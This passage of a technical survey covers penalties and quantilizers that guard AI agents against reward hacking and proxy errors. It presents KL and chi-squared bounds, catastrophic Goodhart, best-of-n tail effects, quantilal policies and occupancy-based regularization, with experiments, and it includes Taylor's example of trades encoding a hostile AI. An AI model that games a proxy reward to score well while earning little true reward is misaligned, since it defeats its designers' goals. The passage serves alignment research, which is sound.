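A larger β therefore protects the agent against more errors but lowers the guaranteed utility. In the four-action example, lowering β from 1 to 0.5 raises V from 1.44 to 2.73, and the agent then takes Bizarre 94% of the time. The guarantee is higher because a smaller β assumes a weaker adversary, so it would be a mistake to choose β to maximize the guarantee.

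The paper also covers a wider family of divergences, for which the indifference result does not always hold. One of its examples penalizes half the chi-squared divergence, which is the variance of the density ratio under γ, with a strength of 0.1 and equal base probabilities for its two actions. The agent then always takes the action with a reward of 1.1. In the worst case, this action is worth 1.05 and the other is worth 0.95. The KL penalty never leads to this outcome, because p* gives some probability to every action that has positive probability under γ.

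Brekelmans and colleagues also trained agents in a small grid world with three penalty strengths and computed the worst-case changes to the reward for each move. An agent gets a reward of 5 for reaching a pill, loses 1 for stepping into water and otherwise gets nothing. The base distribution gives all four directions equal probability. In the square to the left of the pill, the adversary lowers the reward for moving right onto the pill and raises the rewards for moving up or down towards the water. Under the weakest penalty, the agent behaves almost like a maximizer and can withstand only small changes to the rewards.

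The researchers used the indifference result to check the training. An agent has found its best policy if all moves from each square have equal value, counting both the adversary's changes to the rewards and the value of the squares that follow. All the trained agents passed this check. The grid world illustrates the theorem, but it is not evidence that real reward errors resemble the adversary's, because the researchers computed the adversary's changes from the agents' own policies.

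### Starting from the errors

Designers may prefer to start with the reward errors they expect and derive a penalty that guards against them. Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021) showed how in *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization*. The designers choose a set of possible reward errors for each state, and the penalty for a policy is the largest average loss of reward that any error in the set could cause under that policy. For example, if the errors in a state form a list of numbers, one per action, with Euclidean length at most some radius, the penalty is that radius times the Euclidean length of the list of action probabilities. This penalty is smallest when the agent chooses every action with equal probability.

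Using a penalty with a known formula is faster than using a standard robust method, which searches for the worst case at every step of its calculation. On a 5 × 5 grid, Derman and colleagues evaluated a fixed policy in 0.02 seconds with their penalty and in 54.8 seconds with the standard robust method, and got the same values. An ordinary evaluation, without protection against the worst case, took 0.008 seconds. Their method also handles errors about how the environment responds to actions, with an additional penalty.

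They also recover the KL penalty, but from a less natural set of errors. For each action separately, the cost can be anything up to β ln(p(a)/γ(a)). In the example, the limits are −1.44 for Routine, −0.44 for Careful, 0.56 for Clever and 3.56 for Bizarre. This set lies inside the one that Brekelmans and colleagues describe and has the same worst point, but it excludes the case where the proxy is exactly right, because Routine's cost would then be 0, which is above its limit. The set also changes whenever the agent changes p. The budget E_γ[exp(c/β)] ≤ 1 is a more convincing account of what designers don't know, because uncertainty about the proxy should not depend on what the agent decides to do.

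*Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (2023), a later version of this work, lists only four earlier papers that connect robustness with regularization in reinforcement learning. The connection was already well established in statistical learning, where a model makes one prediction at a time.

### Penalties other than KL

*Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka, 2021) proves that the adversarial interpretation extends beyond the KL penalty. The paper describes a policy by its occupancy measure, the discounted share of time the policy spends on each state-action pair. Maximizing any concave function of the occupancy measure is equivalent to a game in which an adversary changes the rewards and incurs a penalty determined by that function. The theorem covers agents that maximize a reward minus a penalty, agents that imitate an expert, and agents that explore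 without any reward.

Husain and colleagues also showed that the resulting policy is optimal for the worst-case reward without the penalty. Under a technical condition that the usual penalties meet, this reward equals the value of the current state minus the discounted average value of the next state. Every action in a state is then equally good in the long run, which is the indifference result again.

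If every concave objective has an adversary, then having one is no reason to prefer the KL penalty. The case for KL has to rest on whether its adversary's budget fits the errors that proxies make. Ortega and Lee acknowledge a similar point about optimality, that someone can always construct an objective that a given policy maximizes.

Husain and colleagues ran a small test with reward errors that they had not derived from the theorem. They trained agents on two simulated control tasks, balancing a pendulum and making a two-legged figure called HalfCheetah run, using a method that rewards randomness in their actions. In the pendulum task, they added a bonus of about 5 whenever the true reward was −5 or lower, so that bad states looked better than they were. In the running task, they added about 3 whenever the true reward was zero or lower. In both tasks, agents earned more true reward with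 some randomness than with none, but too much randomness reduced it.

These results are encouraging, but the guarantee does not explain them. Every error in the test overstated the true reward. An adversary with the KL budget must raise some rewards if it lowers others, so it could not have produced these errors. The randomness might have helped for another reason, such as better exploration during training.

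### Entropy and a uniform base distribution

Many reinforcement learning methods have no explicit base distribution. They add a bonus of β times the entropy of p, H(p) = −Σ p(a) ln p(a), which is highest when all actions are equally likely. With n actions and a uniform γ,

KL(p‖γ) = ln n − H(p).

The objectives with an entropy bonus and with a KL penalty to a uniform base therefore differ only by the constant β ln n. Both agents behave identically because the constant does not affect which p is best, but the guarantee changes because the adversary's budget depends on the exact value of the objective.

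*Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2021) uses an entropy bonus instead of a KL penalty. The constraint on the adversary then becomes Σ exp(c(a)/β) ≤ 1, with no base probabilities to scale the terms down. If c(a) is zero for all n actions, the sum is n, which exceeds 1, so the original reward is not in the robust set. Each term must also be at most 1, so c(a) is never positive and the adversary can never lower a reward. Eysenbach and Levine were somewhat surprised to find that a larger entropy bonus makes the robust set smaller. For example, if the adversary raises every reward by the same amount, that amount must be at least β ln n, which grows with β.

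Brekelmans and colleagues traced both oddities to the missing constant. If the four actions in the example have equal base probabilities and β = 1, the best value of the entropy objective is 5.07, which is more than the proxy utility of any action. An agent can be guaranteed 5.07 only if the adversary has to raise the rewards. Subtracting the missing constant, ln 4 or 1.39, gives 3.69, the value of the KL objective. The robust set then includes the original reward and some lower rewards, and it grows with β as expected.

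The two objectives produce the same behaviour only when the base distribution is uniform. With an entropy bonus and β = 1, the agent in the example would take Bizarre 93% of the time, compared with 35% under the KL penalty to the original γ, because the entropy bonus doesn't depend on how rarely people take that action.

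## Which hidden errors each rule guards against

A quantilizer caps every density ratio, while a KL penalty allows a few very large ones if the agent's average log ratio stays small. Choosing a divergence means making an assumption about how the proxy's errors are distributed under γ, particularly in the tails. The cap protects against any non-negative hidden cost with a known average under γ. The KL penalty protects only if large costs are exponentially rare, and a chi-squared penalty falls in between.

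### Three bounds on the expected cost

Write r(a) for the density ratio p(a)/γ(a). The agent's expected hidden cost is then

E_p[c] = E_γ[r × c],

which is large when the agent favours the very actions on which the proxy is most wrong. If c is never negative and averages k under γ, this is at most k times the largest value of r, which is Taylor's bound.

Suppose designers also know the standard deviation σ of the cost under γ. The ratio r always averages 1 under γ, so

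E_p[c] − k = E_γ[(r − 1) × (c − k)].

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality states that the average of a product is at most the product of the two root-mean-squares. For c − k the root-mean-square is σ. For r − 1 it is the square root of the chi-squared divergence χ², which is the variance of r under γ. Hence

E_p[c] ≤ k + σ√χ².

The bound is exact when c − k is proportional to r − 1, so this adversary raises costs linearly with the density ratio. Costs may be negative here, unlike in Taylor's bound. Many methods subtract β × χ² instead of a multiple of the square root of χ². This corresponds to an adversary who may choose any σ but incurs a penalty of σ²/(4β).

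For the KL penalty, the duality behind the adversary's budget gives, for every β above zero,

E_p[c] ≤ β KL(p‖γ) + b, where b = β ln E_γ[exp(c/β)].

This is useful only if b is finite. If the costs are normally distributed, b equals k + σ²/(2β), which is finite for every β. If the probability of a cost above x falls like exp(−x/s), b is finite only when β is larger than s. If it falls more slowly than any exponential, the cost is heavy-tailed and b is infinite for every β.

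| What the designers limit | What they must know about the cost under γ | Bound on the agent's expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Largest density ratio, M | c is never negative and has mean k | k × M |
| Chi-squared divergence, χ² | Mean k and standard deviation σ | k + σ√χ² |
| KL divergence | b = β ln E_γ[exp(c/β)] is finite | b + β × KL |

The three limits belong to the family of Rényi divergences, which *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses to study reward errors. Order 1 is the KL divergence, order 2 is ln(1 + χ²), and infinite order is the logarithm of the largest density ratio. The divergence never falls as the order rises, so the same limit at a higher order is always at least as strict.

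### Two agents compared

In the four-action example, the KL agent with β = 1 is closer to γ than the 0.2-quantilizer is in KL divergence, but further away by the other two measures.

| | 0.2-quantilizer | KL agent, β = 1 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Average proxy utility | 2.15 | 2.63 |
| KL divergence from γ | 1.61 | 1.19 |
| √χ² | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| Largest density ratio | 5 | 35 |
| True utility if only Bizarre has a cost, of 10 | 1.65 | −0.90 |
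| True utility if only Clever has a cost, of 0.53 | 1.65 | 2.45 |

Both hidden errors in the table average 0.1 under γ. The quantilizer loses 0.5 in either case, because it takes Bizarre and Clever exactly five times as often as γ does. The KL agent loses very little from a small error on a common action, but it loses 3.53 if the whole error is on Bizarre. The chi-squared bound on that loss is 3.58, so no error with the same mean and spread could cause a much larger one.

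The KL agent's guarantee of 1.44 assumes a budget of 1, so it does not apply to the cost on Bizarre, which uses 221. Raising the budget enough to cover that cost lowers the guarantee to −3.96, which is still a valid lower bound but too low to be reassuring. A designer would prefer the KL agent if they expect many moderate errors and the quantilizer if they fear one rare disaster.

### Heavy tails and catastrophic Goodhart

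The problem can become much worse with more than four actions. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the proxy utility is heavy-tailed under γ, an agent can make its average proxy utility arbitrarily high while keeping its KL divergence from γ arbitrarily small.

The proof picks a high threshold t and raises the probability of scoring above t to a/t, for some constant a, while keeping the relative probabilities of outcomes on each side of the threshold the same. This adds at least about a to the average score. The KL divergence is roughly a/t times the logarithm of the factor by which the probability of scoring above t rose from its value under γ. With a heavy tail, that logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks to zero as t increases.

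For example, suppose the chance of a score above t is 1/t³ for t of at least 1, so the average score is 1.5. An agent that raises the chance of exceeding 1,000 from one in a billion to one in a hundred adds about 15 to its average score at a KL divergence of 0.15. If it instead raises the chance of exceeding one million to one in 100,000, it again adds about 15, but the divergence is only 0.0003. With an exponential tail, where the chance of exceeding t is exp(−t), raising the chances of exceeding the same thresholds to the same levels adds about 10 in each case at a KL divergence of about 10, so the higher threshold doesn't reduce the divergence.

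In the power-law example, the chi-squared divergence rises instead, with √χ² going from about 316 to 10,000 between the two thresholds. But if the chance of exceeding t is 1/t^1.5, so that the average is finite but the variance is infinite, the same construction drives χ² to zero too. A cap on the density ratio still works in that case.

The result is a catastrophe because true utility may barely improve. By a companion theorem, if true utility is light-tailed under γ, an agent with a small KL divergence can change its average true utility only a little. So when only the error is heavy-tailed, some agents have enormous proxy utility and almost no KL penalty, yet are no more useful than the base distribution. Kwa and colleagues extended the result to language models, where adding a token always has the same effect on the text and the reward depends only on the finished text.

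These agents exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and divergence would both keep growing under a fixed penalty, which might still produce useful behaviour. They also note that bounding the reward rules out the problem. However, bounding can create a new error. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, so clipping a trading agent's rewards would remove its incentive to account for the size of its largest gains and losses.

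### Light tails are not enough

Kwa and colleagues also proved that if true utility and error are independent and light-tailed, and true utility has no upper limit, then the KL agent's average true utility grows without limit as β falls to zero. Under these conditions, a weaker penalty is better, so there is no reason to optimize mildly.

They found the same divide between heavy-tailed and light-tailed errors for an agent that draws at random from the actions scoring above a threshold, as a quantilizer does. If the error is independent of true utility and has a much heavier tail, then as the threshold rises, nearly every action above it scores that high because of an extreme error. Such errors carry no information about true utility, so the average true utility of these actions falls back to that of the base distribution. If the errors are sufficiently light-tailed, the average instead grows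 without limit. The quantilizer's cap on expected cost holds in both cases, but with heavy-tailed errors, a very small q loses all the benefit of selecting.

The positive results require the proxy's error to be independent of true utility, and Kwa and colleagues show how easily they fail otherwise. In their example, true utility follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The proxy is exact when true utility is outside the range from −1 to 1, and has a bell-shaped error with mean 0 and standard deviation 2 inside it. The proxy is therefore right on average at every level of true utility, and no tail is heavy. But true utility exceeds 6 in only about one draw in a billion, while a mediocre action, with true utility between −1 and 1, scores above 6 in about one in a thousand. Raising the threshold therefore selects mediocre actions almost exclusively.

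Recent work on best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers from γ and keeps the one with the highest proxy utility, finds the same effect. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treated the choice as a contest between the best-scoring correct answer and the best-scoring wrong one. If both kinds of answer have bell-shaped scores, the higher average wins when n is small and the wider spread wins when n is large. Wrong answers catch up at roughly

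n = exp( (difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²) ).

With a difference in means of 1, this is about 7 when the wrong answers' standard deviation is larger by 0.5, and about 3,000 when it is larger by 0.25. A developer who tested only up to n = 100 would see trouble in the first case but steady improvement in the second.

In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) proved a more general version for bounded true rewards. When the error is independent of true reward, the true reward from best-of-n approaches the best possible value if errors are bell-shaped, plateaus if they have exponential tails, and eventually returns to the base average if they are heavy-tailed. When the error's spread depends on true reward, best-of-n with bell-shaped errors ends at whatever level of true reward has the widest errors, which may be worse than choosing at random. In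 one simulation where this happened, the proxy still ranked 83% of answer pairs correctly.

### Measured tails

Kwa and colleagues examined the scores of two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and a smaller model based on Pythia 1.4B. Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by a chat model looked roughly bell-shaped, as did the smaller model's scores for random strings of tokens. Starling's scores for 30,000 random strings were harder to classify. They also searched for strings with extreme scores. An agent that produced the highest-scoring string they found 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 and would raise its average score by less than 0.03, so the theorem's exploit, which gains a lot of reward with little KL divergence, was not available.

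These measurements describe the proxy, but the theorems depend on the error. A light-tailed proxy could be the sum of a true utility and an error whose heavy tails cancel, although Kwa and colleagues consider this unlikely. They are more troubled that, in earlier experiments, optimizing small reward models eventually lowered true reward, which should not happen if errors are light-tailed and independent. They favor the explanation that the errors are not independent, and conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain the success of training on human feedback.

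Later work mostly agrees about the tails. Zhang and colleagues describe common open reward models as approximately light-tailed on ordinary prompts. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses a reward model as a stand-in for true reward and plots its scores for 8,192 responses to each of four prompts. The scores depart systematically from a bell curve, especially in the tails. These departures undermine formulas that assume a bell curve all the way out, but they don't imply that the tails are heavy.

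Gui and colleagues came closest to measuring the error itself, because they used tasks whose answers a program can check. They tested learned reward models on mathematics, science, general knowledge, instruction following and programming, with 32 responses per prompt from four language models. The highest-scoring answers were rarely worse than average, and only in programming. In a separate test with 256 answers per problem, four reward models showed no clear decline on two sets of mathematics problems when given both question and answer. Without the question, one model's accuracy on the harder set peaked at n = 4 and had fallen by 6 percentage points at n = 256.

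Gui and colleagues proved that a flaw confined to the top fraction δ of scores has little effect on best-of-n until n is around 1/δ, so a test with 32 responses reveals almost nothing about the top thousandth. In one of their simulations with heavy-tailed error, true reward was still rising at n = 512, although it must eventually fall. Reinforcement learning can push a model much further into the tail than any test of this kind reaches.

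Where the errors lie matters as well as how large they are. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, sorted the responses a language model produced during training by whether every token was supported by the reward model's training data. The reward model picked the better of two responses, as judged by a larger reward model, 75.9% of the time when the responses were supported and 58.1% when they were not. Unsupported responses became more common as training went on. Real errors thus tend to fall where an adversary would put them, on responses that optimization makes more likely and that are rare in the reward model's training data.

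### Chi-squared preference optimization

A KL penalty can be too weak even when no reward is extreme. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) studies language models trained on a fixed set of human comparisons between pairs of answers drawn from γ. Fitting a reward to such data makes the reward's squared error small on average under γ, but it does not control the exponential moment that the KL bound needs unless the errors have some further property. By the Cauchy–Schwarz argument, the chi-squared divergence then determines how much of this accuracy carries over to the trained model. Laidlaw and colleagues use the same inequality for agents that take many actions in a row.

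Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with four answers. The reference model gives the first answer a probability of 1/2, two rare answers a probability of 1/(2n) each, and the fourth the rest. The first answer has a true reward of 0.5, one of the rare answers has a reward of 1, and the other two answers have a reward of 0. The data has a substantial chance of containing neither rare answer. The learner then cannot tell which rare answer is good and may fit a reward that swaps their values.

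When n = 100 and the learner has made this mistake, an agent with a KL penalty and β = 0.1 gives the worthless rare answer with probability 60%. Its average true reward is 0.20, below the reference model's 0.255. If the penalty is instead half the chi-squared divergence, with the same β, the probability of the rare answer falls to 3.5% and the average true reward is 0.48. No choice of β raises the KL agent's average true reward above about 0.42, because it gives the rare answer too often when β is small and the fourth answer, which is also worthless, too often when β is large.

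This is because the KL agent multiplies base probabilities by exp(U/β), whereas the chi-squared agent multiplies them by U − t for actions with U above a threshold t and gives the rest zero probability. If rewards span a range R, the density ratio can reach about exp(R/β) under KL but stays within a constant factor of 1 + R/β under chi-squared. For R = 1 and β = 0.1, exp(R/β) is about 22,026 and 1 + R/β is 11.

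Their method, chi-squared preference optimization, changes one line of direct preference optimization, a common technique that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. It replaces the logarithm of the density ratio with the sum of the ratio and its logarithm, which penalizes both the KL and chi-squared divergences. Huang and colleagues proved that, with a suitable β, the trained model falls short of any comparison policy by at most an amount proportional to √(C/n), where C is the comparison policy's average density ratio, or 1 + χ². The model therefore does nearly as well as any policy that the data cover well. For methods such as direct preference optimization, the corresponding bound depends on the worst-covered policy that training could produce.

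The theorem assumes that the language model can represent the ideal solution and that people's choices follow a standard statistical model, in which they are more likely to choose the better answer when the difference in reward is larger. The theorem's constants grow exponentially with the range of rewards, and the best β depends on quantities that developers don't know. The theorem is more useful for justifying the choice of divergence than for predicting how well a particular model will perform.

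Zhang and colleagues tested the wider Rényi family on a small language model. They made its rewards heavy-tailed by raising each score to a power of 6, 8 or 10 while keeping its sign. Under a KL penalty, the score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed as training continued. Under penalties of order 2 to 10, it usually rose and levelled off. They saw a similar contrast when they used training to search for token sequences that exploit a reward model. Part of the improvement may come from a stronger penalty overall, because they kept β at 1 and a higher-order divergence is never smaller than KL. The transformation would not have affected a quantilizer, because it leaves the ranking of scores unchanged.

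Protecting against large errors limits improvement when the proxy is good. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) compares ways of choosing among up to 1,024 sampled answers. Exponential weights, which correspond to KL, eventually lowered true reward as the number of samples grew. Linear weights, which correspond to chi-squared, avoided this decline but stopped improving early. A method that moved between the two according to each prompt's scores did better than either. Its estimates of tail heaviness varied widely across 500 prompts, but they do not show that reward errors are often heavy-tailed, because Hsu and colleagues call a tail heavy when many answers score close to the maximum.

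### Cutting off the top

All of these rules favour the highest-scoring actions, though they limit how much. But when errors are heavy-tailed, the very highest scores carry almost no information about true utility, and somewhat lower scores can be a better sign of quality. An agent that knew exactly how true utility varied with score would choose an action with the score at which true utility peaks, and ignore actions that scored higher.

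A quantilizer never does this, but the agent in *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* sometimes does, because the bound on its errors accounts for the uncertainty of each utility estimate. An error counts for less when the estimate is uncertain, so the adversary can assign large losses to uncertain actions while using little of the allowed error.

A simplified version with bell-shaped estimates shows the effect. Let the estimate for action a have mean U(a) and standard deviation s(a), and measure a miss by c²/(2s²). Suppose the average miss under γ is at most ε. By the argument behind Taylor's first result, the average miss under an agent whose density ratios are at most 1/q is no more than ε/q. The largest expected cost that fits within this limit is the square root of (2ε/q) × E_p[s²], so the agent can count on

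E_p[U] − √( (2ε/q) × E_p[s²] ).

In the four-action example, let s be 5 for Bizarre and 0.5 for the other actions, and let ε be 0.1. The 0.2-quantilizer has an average proxy utility of 2.15, but its 5% chance of taking Bizarre raises E_p[s²] to about 1.49, so it guarantees only 0.93. Always taking Clever guarantees 1.49. Adding even a slight chance of Bizarre would lower that guarantee, so the agent does best by never taking Bizarre, even though it has the highest score.

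The calculation above lets the adversary use the full ε/q on the agent's own actions, which may be more than the original bound under γ allows. If the adversary must respect the original bound instead, the agent's best density ratio is proportional to (U(a) − t)/s(a)² for actions that score above a threshold t. Bizarre then has a small probability instead of zero. In both versions, designers need to know which scores are doubtful as well as the average size of the error, and the agent's uncertainty estimates become another proxy that can be wrong.

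## Many actions in a row

Taylor's bound on expected cost covers a single choice, but designers can decide what counts as one. An agent can quantilize each move separately, or it can treat a whole plan as one action and quantilize over plans. The same q gives much weaker protection when applied move by move, because the density ratio of a sequence is the product of the ratios at its steps.

### Two games

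Taylor's example has two independent games. In each, the agent names a number between 0 and 1 and gets that much proxy utility, and the base distribution is uniform. If the agent quantilizes each game at 12.5%, it draws both numbers from between 0.875 and 1. Such a pair has probability 1/64 under the base distribution. If all the hidden cost falls on these pairs, the agent's expected cost is 64 times the base cost, although the factor for each game is 8.

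The agent could instead rank pairs of numbers by their sum and draw from the top 12.5%, the pairs that add up to at least 1.5. These include many less extreme pairs, such as 0.6 and 0.95. No pair is more than 8 times as likely as under the base distribution, so the expected cost is at most 8 times the base cost. The average total is 1.67, compared with 1.875 for quantilizing each number separately and 1 for the base distribution.

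Quantilizing each game separately can also stay within a joint limit of 8 if each step is milder. With two games, the agent can keep the top 35% in each and average a total of 1.65, almost as good as the 1.67 from joint quantilizing. With 100 games, the loss is much larger. The factor for each game can be only about 1.02, so the agent has to keep the top 98% in each, and its total averages 51, compared with 50 for the base distribution. Quantilizing all 100 games jointly at 12.5% gives about 54.8. Quantilizing each game at 12.5% would give 93.75, but the joint cost could then be 8¹⁰⁰ times the base cost.

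### Costs that add up

Quantilizing step by step is safe if the cost of a sequence is the sum of separate costs for its steps. The agent's expected cost at each step is then at most 1/q times the base cost of that step, so its total expected cost is at most 1/q times the total base cost, however many steps there are. Costs plausibly add up this way for a delivery robot that might scratch a door frame at each doorway.

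Taylor used a stock-trading program to show how badly the assumption can fail. Each minute, the program buys or sells one share of Google, and the base distribution gives each action probability one half. Another computer happens to record each purchase as a 0 and each sale as a 1, and after a million minutes it runs the resulting file as software. If the trades encode a hostile AI, the result is catastrophic, even though no single trade is harmful.

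Each trade in the harmful sequence has a density ratio of 2, so the additive assumption implies that the sequence is at most twice as costly as random trading. But if the program is n bits long, the ratio for the whole sequence is 2ⁿ, so the joint bound is useless for any program of realistic length.

Taylor did not expect step-by-step quantilizing to produce the code. A 0.5-quantilizer with two equally likely options makes the better trade each minute, and the resulting pattern would form a working program only by an extraordinary coincidence. But an agent that wrote the code on purpose would also be acceptable under the additive assumption. Taylor left open whether a weaker assumption could allow ordinary step-by-step quantilizing and still rule out such an agent.

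### Sums and products over 100 steps

KL divergence grows more slowly with the number of steps, because the logarithm turns a product of ratios into a sum. Suppose that at each of 100 independent steps, the base distribution takes an unusual action with probability 0.1 and the agent takes it with probability 0.2:

| Measure of distance from γ | One step | 100 steps |
|---|---:|---:|
| KL divergence | 0.044 | 4.4 |
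| Chi-squared divergence | 0.11 | about 38,000 |
| Largest density ratio | 2 | about 10³⁰ |

The ratio is largest for the sequence in which the agent takes the unusual action all 100 times. The agent's probability of doing this is only about 10⁻⁷⁰, but the base probability is 10⁻¹⁰⁰, so the quantilizer's adversary can assign the sequence a cost large enough to matter. In a typical run, the agent takes the unusual action about 20 times, and such a run is only about 85 times more likely under the agent than under the base distribution. The KL divergence reflects these typical runs, since 4.4 is roughly the logarithm of 85.

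This makes a KL penalty practical for long sequences. But an agent gets the same penalty if it follows the base distribution at 99 steps and always takes an action with a base probability of 1.2% at the remaining step. A limit on total KL therefore allows either a slight bias at every step or one large departure.

### Quantilal policies

Kosoy extended the quantilizer's game to Markov decision processes, the standard model of sequential choice. The environment is in one of finitely many states, and the agent's action determines the probabilities of the next state. Each state has a reward, and later rewards count for less. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and a reference policy replaces the base distribution.

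The adversary assigns each state a penalty of zero or more, subject to the reference policy's average penalty being at most k. This is a form of the additive assumption, because a state's penalty doesn't depend on how the agent got there. As in a single choice, the adversary does best by putting the whole penalty where the density ratio is largest. The ratio now compares occupancy measures, the discounted shares of time that the two policies spend in each state. A policy therefore guarantees

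average reward − k × (largest ratio of its occupancy measure to the reference policy's).

Kosoy calls a policy quantilal if it maximizes this guarantee. If the agent could divide its time among states freely, it would quantilize over states. But it may have to pass through some states to reach others, so in general it can't just sample from a top fraction of them.

Whether this protects against the stock-trading catastrophe depends on what a state includes. If the state is only the current share price, the adversary cannot penalize a pattern of trades. It can penalize a harmful pattern if the state is the full record of trades, but a million trades have 2^1,000,000 possible records.

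Like a quantilizer, an agent with a quantilal policy may have to randomize. Suppose a robot chooses between two routes at the start and then stays on its route almost all the time. The reference policy takes each route half the time, the routes have rewards of 1 and 0.9, and k is 0.3. Always taking the better route doubles the time spent there compared with the reference policy, so it guarantees 1 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.4. Choosing the route with a fair coin guarantees 0.95 − 0.3 = 0.65, which is the best possible guarantee.

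However, Kosoy proved that when rewards lose a fixed fraction of their weight at each step, some quantilal policy depends only on the current state, so the agent does not need a memory. If a policy uses its history, averaging its action probabilities in each state gives a policy that doesn't, and that spends the same share of time in each state as the original.

Finding a quantilal policy is a linear programming problem, meaning that the objective and constraints are linear. The unknowns are the share of time for each state-action pair and a cap M on the density ratio. The objective is the average reward minus k × M. The constraints make the shares consistent with the environment's transition probabilities and keep each state's share to at most M times its reference share. Standard methods solve such problems in polynomial time, so the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the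 problem's size.

Kosoy first gave a polynomial-time algorithm that approximates a quantilal policy to any accuracy. In *Computing an exact quantilal policy*, Kosoy (2018) then showed that an exact one can also be computed in polynomial time. Both algorithms need a complete list of states and their transition probabilities, which designers may have for a small board game but not for city traffic.

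### Correlated proxies

Laidlaw and colleagues assume that the proxy correlates with the true reward, rather than limiting its average error. They call a proxy r-correlated if this correlation is r > 0 over the state-action pairs that the base policy visits. The ambiguity set contains every true reward that has this correlation with the proxy. The true reward and the proxy can differ without limit on pairs that the base policy never visits, and by a large amount on pairs it rarely visits.

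A learned reward can be an r-correlated proxy. If its mean squared error under the base policy is at most 10% of the true reward's variance, r is at least 0.9. Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking as optimizing a policy for an r-correlated proxy and getting less true reward than the base policy earns.

Their main theorem gives a lower bound on the change in true reward. Let x be the policy's gain in average proxy reward over the base policy, measured in standard deviations of the proxy under the base policy, and let y be the corresponding gain in true reward. Then

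y ≥ (x − √(1 − r²) × √χ²) / r,

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the two policies' occupancy measures. The bound applies to policies that never visit a state-action pair the base policy never visits.

To prove the bound, we rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the base policy, then subtract r times the true reward from the proxy. The remainder has mean 0 and variance 1 − r² under the base policy. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, applied as it was for a single choice, implies that the remainder's average under the new policy is at most √(1 − r²) × √χ². This average equals x − ry, so rearranging gives the bound.

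In the four-action example, the 0.2-quantilizer has x = 1.61 and √χ² = 2. If the correlation r is 0.8, its true utility is at least 0.51 standard deviations above the base distribution's. This bound is positive for any r above about 0.59. The KL agent with β = 1 has a higher proxy utility, but r must be above about 0.79 for its bound to be positive, because its √χ² is 3.5.

An agent that could choose any distribution over state-action pairs could always make the bound positive by slightly raising the probability of each pair in proportion to how far its proxy reward exceeds the average. Agents in real environments can't choose so freely. For every r between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct an environment in which some policy improves both proxy and true reward, but no policy has a positive bound. In these environments, part of the proxy's variation comes from states the agent can't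 influence. Designers can still avoid reward hacking by keeping the base policy when they find no policy with a positive bound.

### Why penalties on actions can fail

Training methods for language models usually penalize differences in the two policies' action probabilities in each state, not in the time they spend in each state. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that no such penalty guarantees an improvement in every environment. For any f-divergence (a family that includes KL and chi-squared), any penalty that increases with the average divergence, and any r between 0 and 1, they construct an environment with an r-correlated proxy where some policy raises the penalized proxy reward but earns less true reward than the base policy.

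In the construction, the agent can wait in one state or leave for another from which it can't return. The waiting state is good but has a low proxy reward, while the other is bad but has a high one. Suppose the discount factor is 0.99, and the base policy leaves with probability 1% at each step while the new policy leaves with probability 2%. The KL divergence between these action distributions is only 0.004, but the bad state's share of discounted time rises from a half to about two thirds. The proof fixes the penalty first, then chooses a discount factor close enough to 1 that even a tiny change per step has a large effect. A penalty on occupancy measures would account for this shift.

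The problem doesn't arise when a language model writes a single answer. Only one sequence of tokens leads to any given text, and adding a given token to that text always has the same result, so a KL penalty summed over tokens equals the KL divergence between occupancy measures. The two can differ when a model's actions have uncertain effects, for example when it uses tools or has a long conversation.

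### Experiments in five environments

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties on traffic control, language-model training and three other tasks:

- In a pandemic simulator, the agent sets the level of lockdown, and the proxy omits the political cost.
- In a simulator of people with type 1 diabetes, the agent gives insulin. The true reward measures health risk, but the proxy emphasizes the price of insulin.
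- In a small grid world, a robot waters tomatoes, but it gets extra proxy reward for standing in a sprinkler, from where all the tomatoes appear watered.

The base policies imitated a model of human drivers, a mixture of real and invented lockdown strategies, and a standard insulin controller. For the tomatoes, the base policy was a well-trained robot that acted at random 10% of the time. To penalize occupancy measures, the researchers trained a second network to distinguish the agent's state-action pairs from the base policy's, which gave them an estimate of the density ratio. They call this method occupancy-regularized policy optimization, or ORPO. The table gives the median true reward over five runs:

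| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Tomatoes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 |
| KL on occupancy | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | 6.86 |
| Chi-squared on occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
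| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

The difference is clearest in the glucose task. An agent that gives slightly less insulin at each step stays close to the base policy's actions, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. Penalties on actions therefore prevented disaster without improving on the base policy, while penalties on occupancy brought the agent close to one trained on the true reward.

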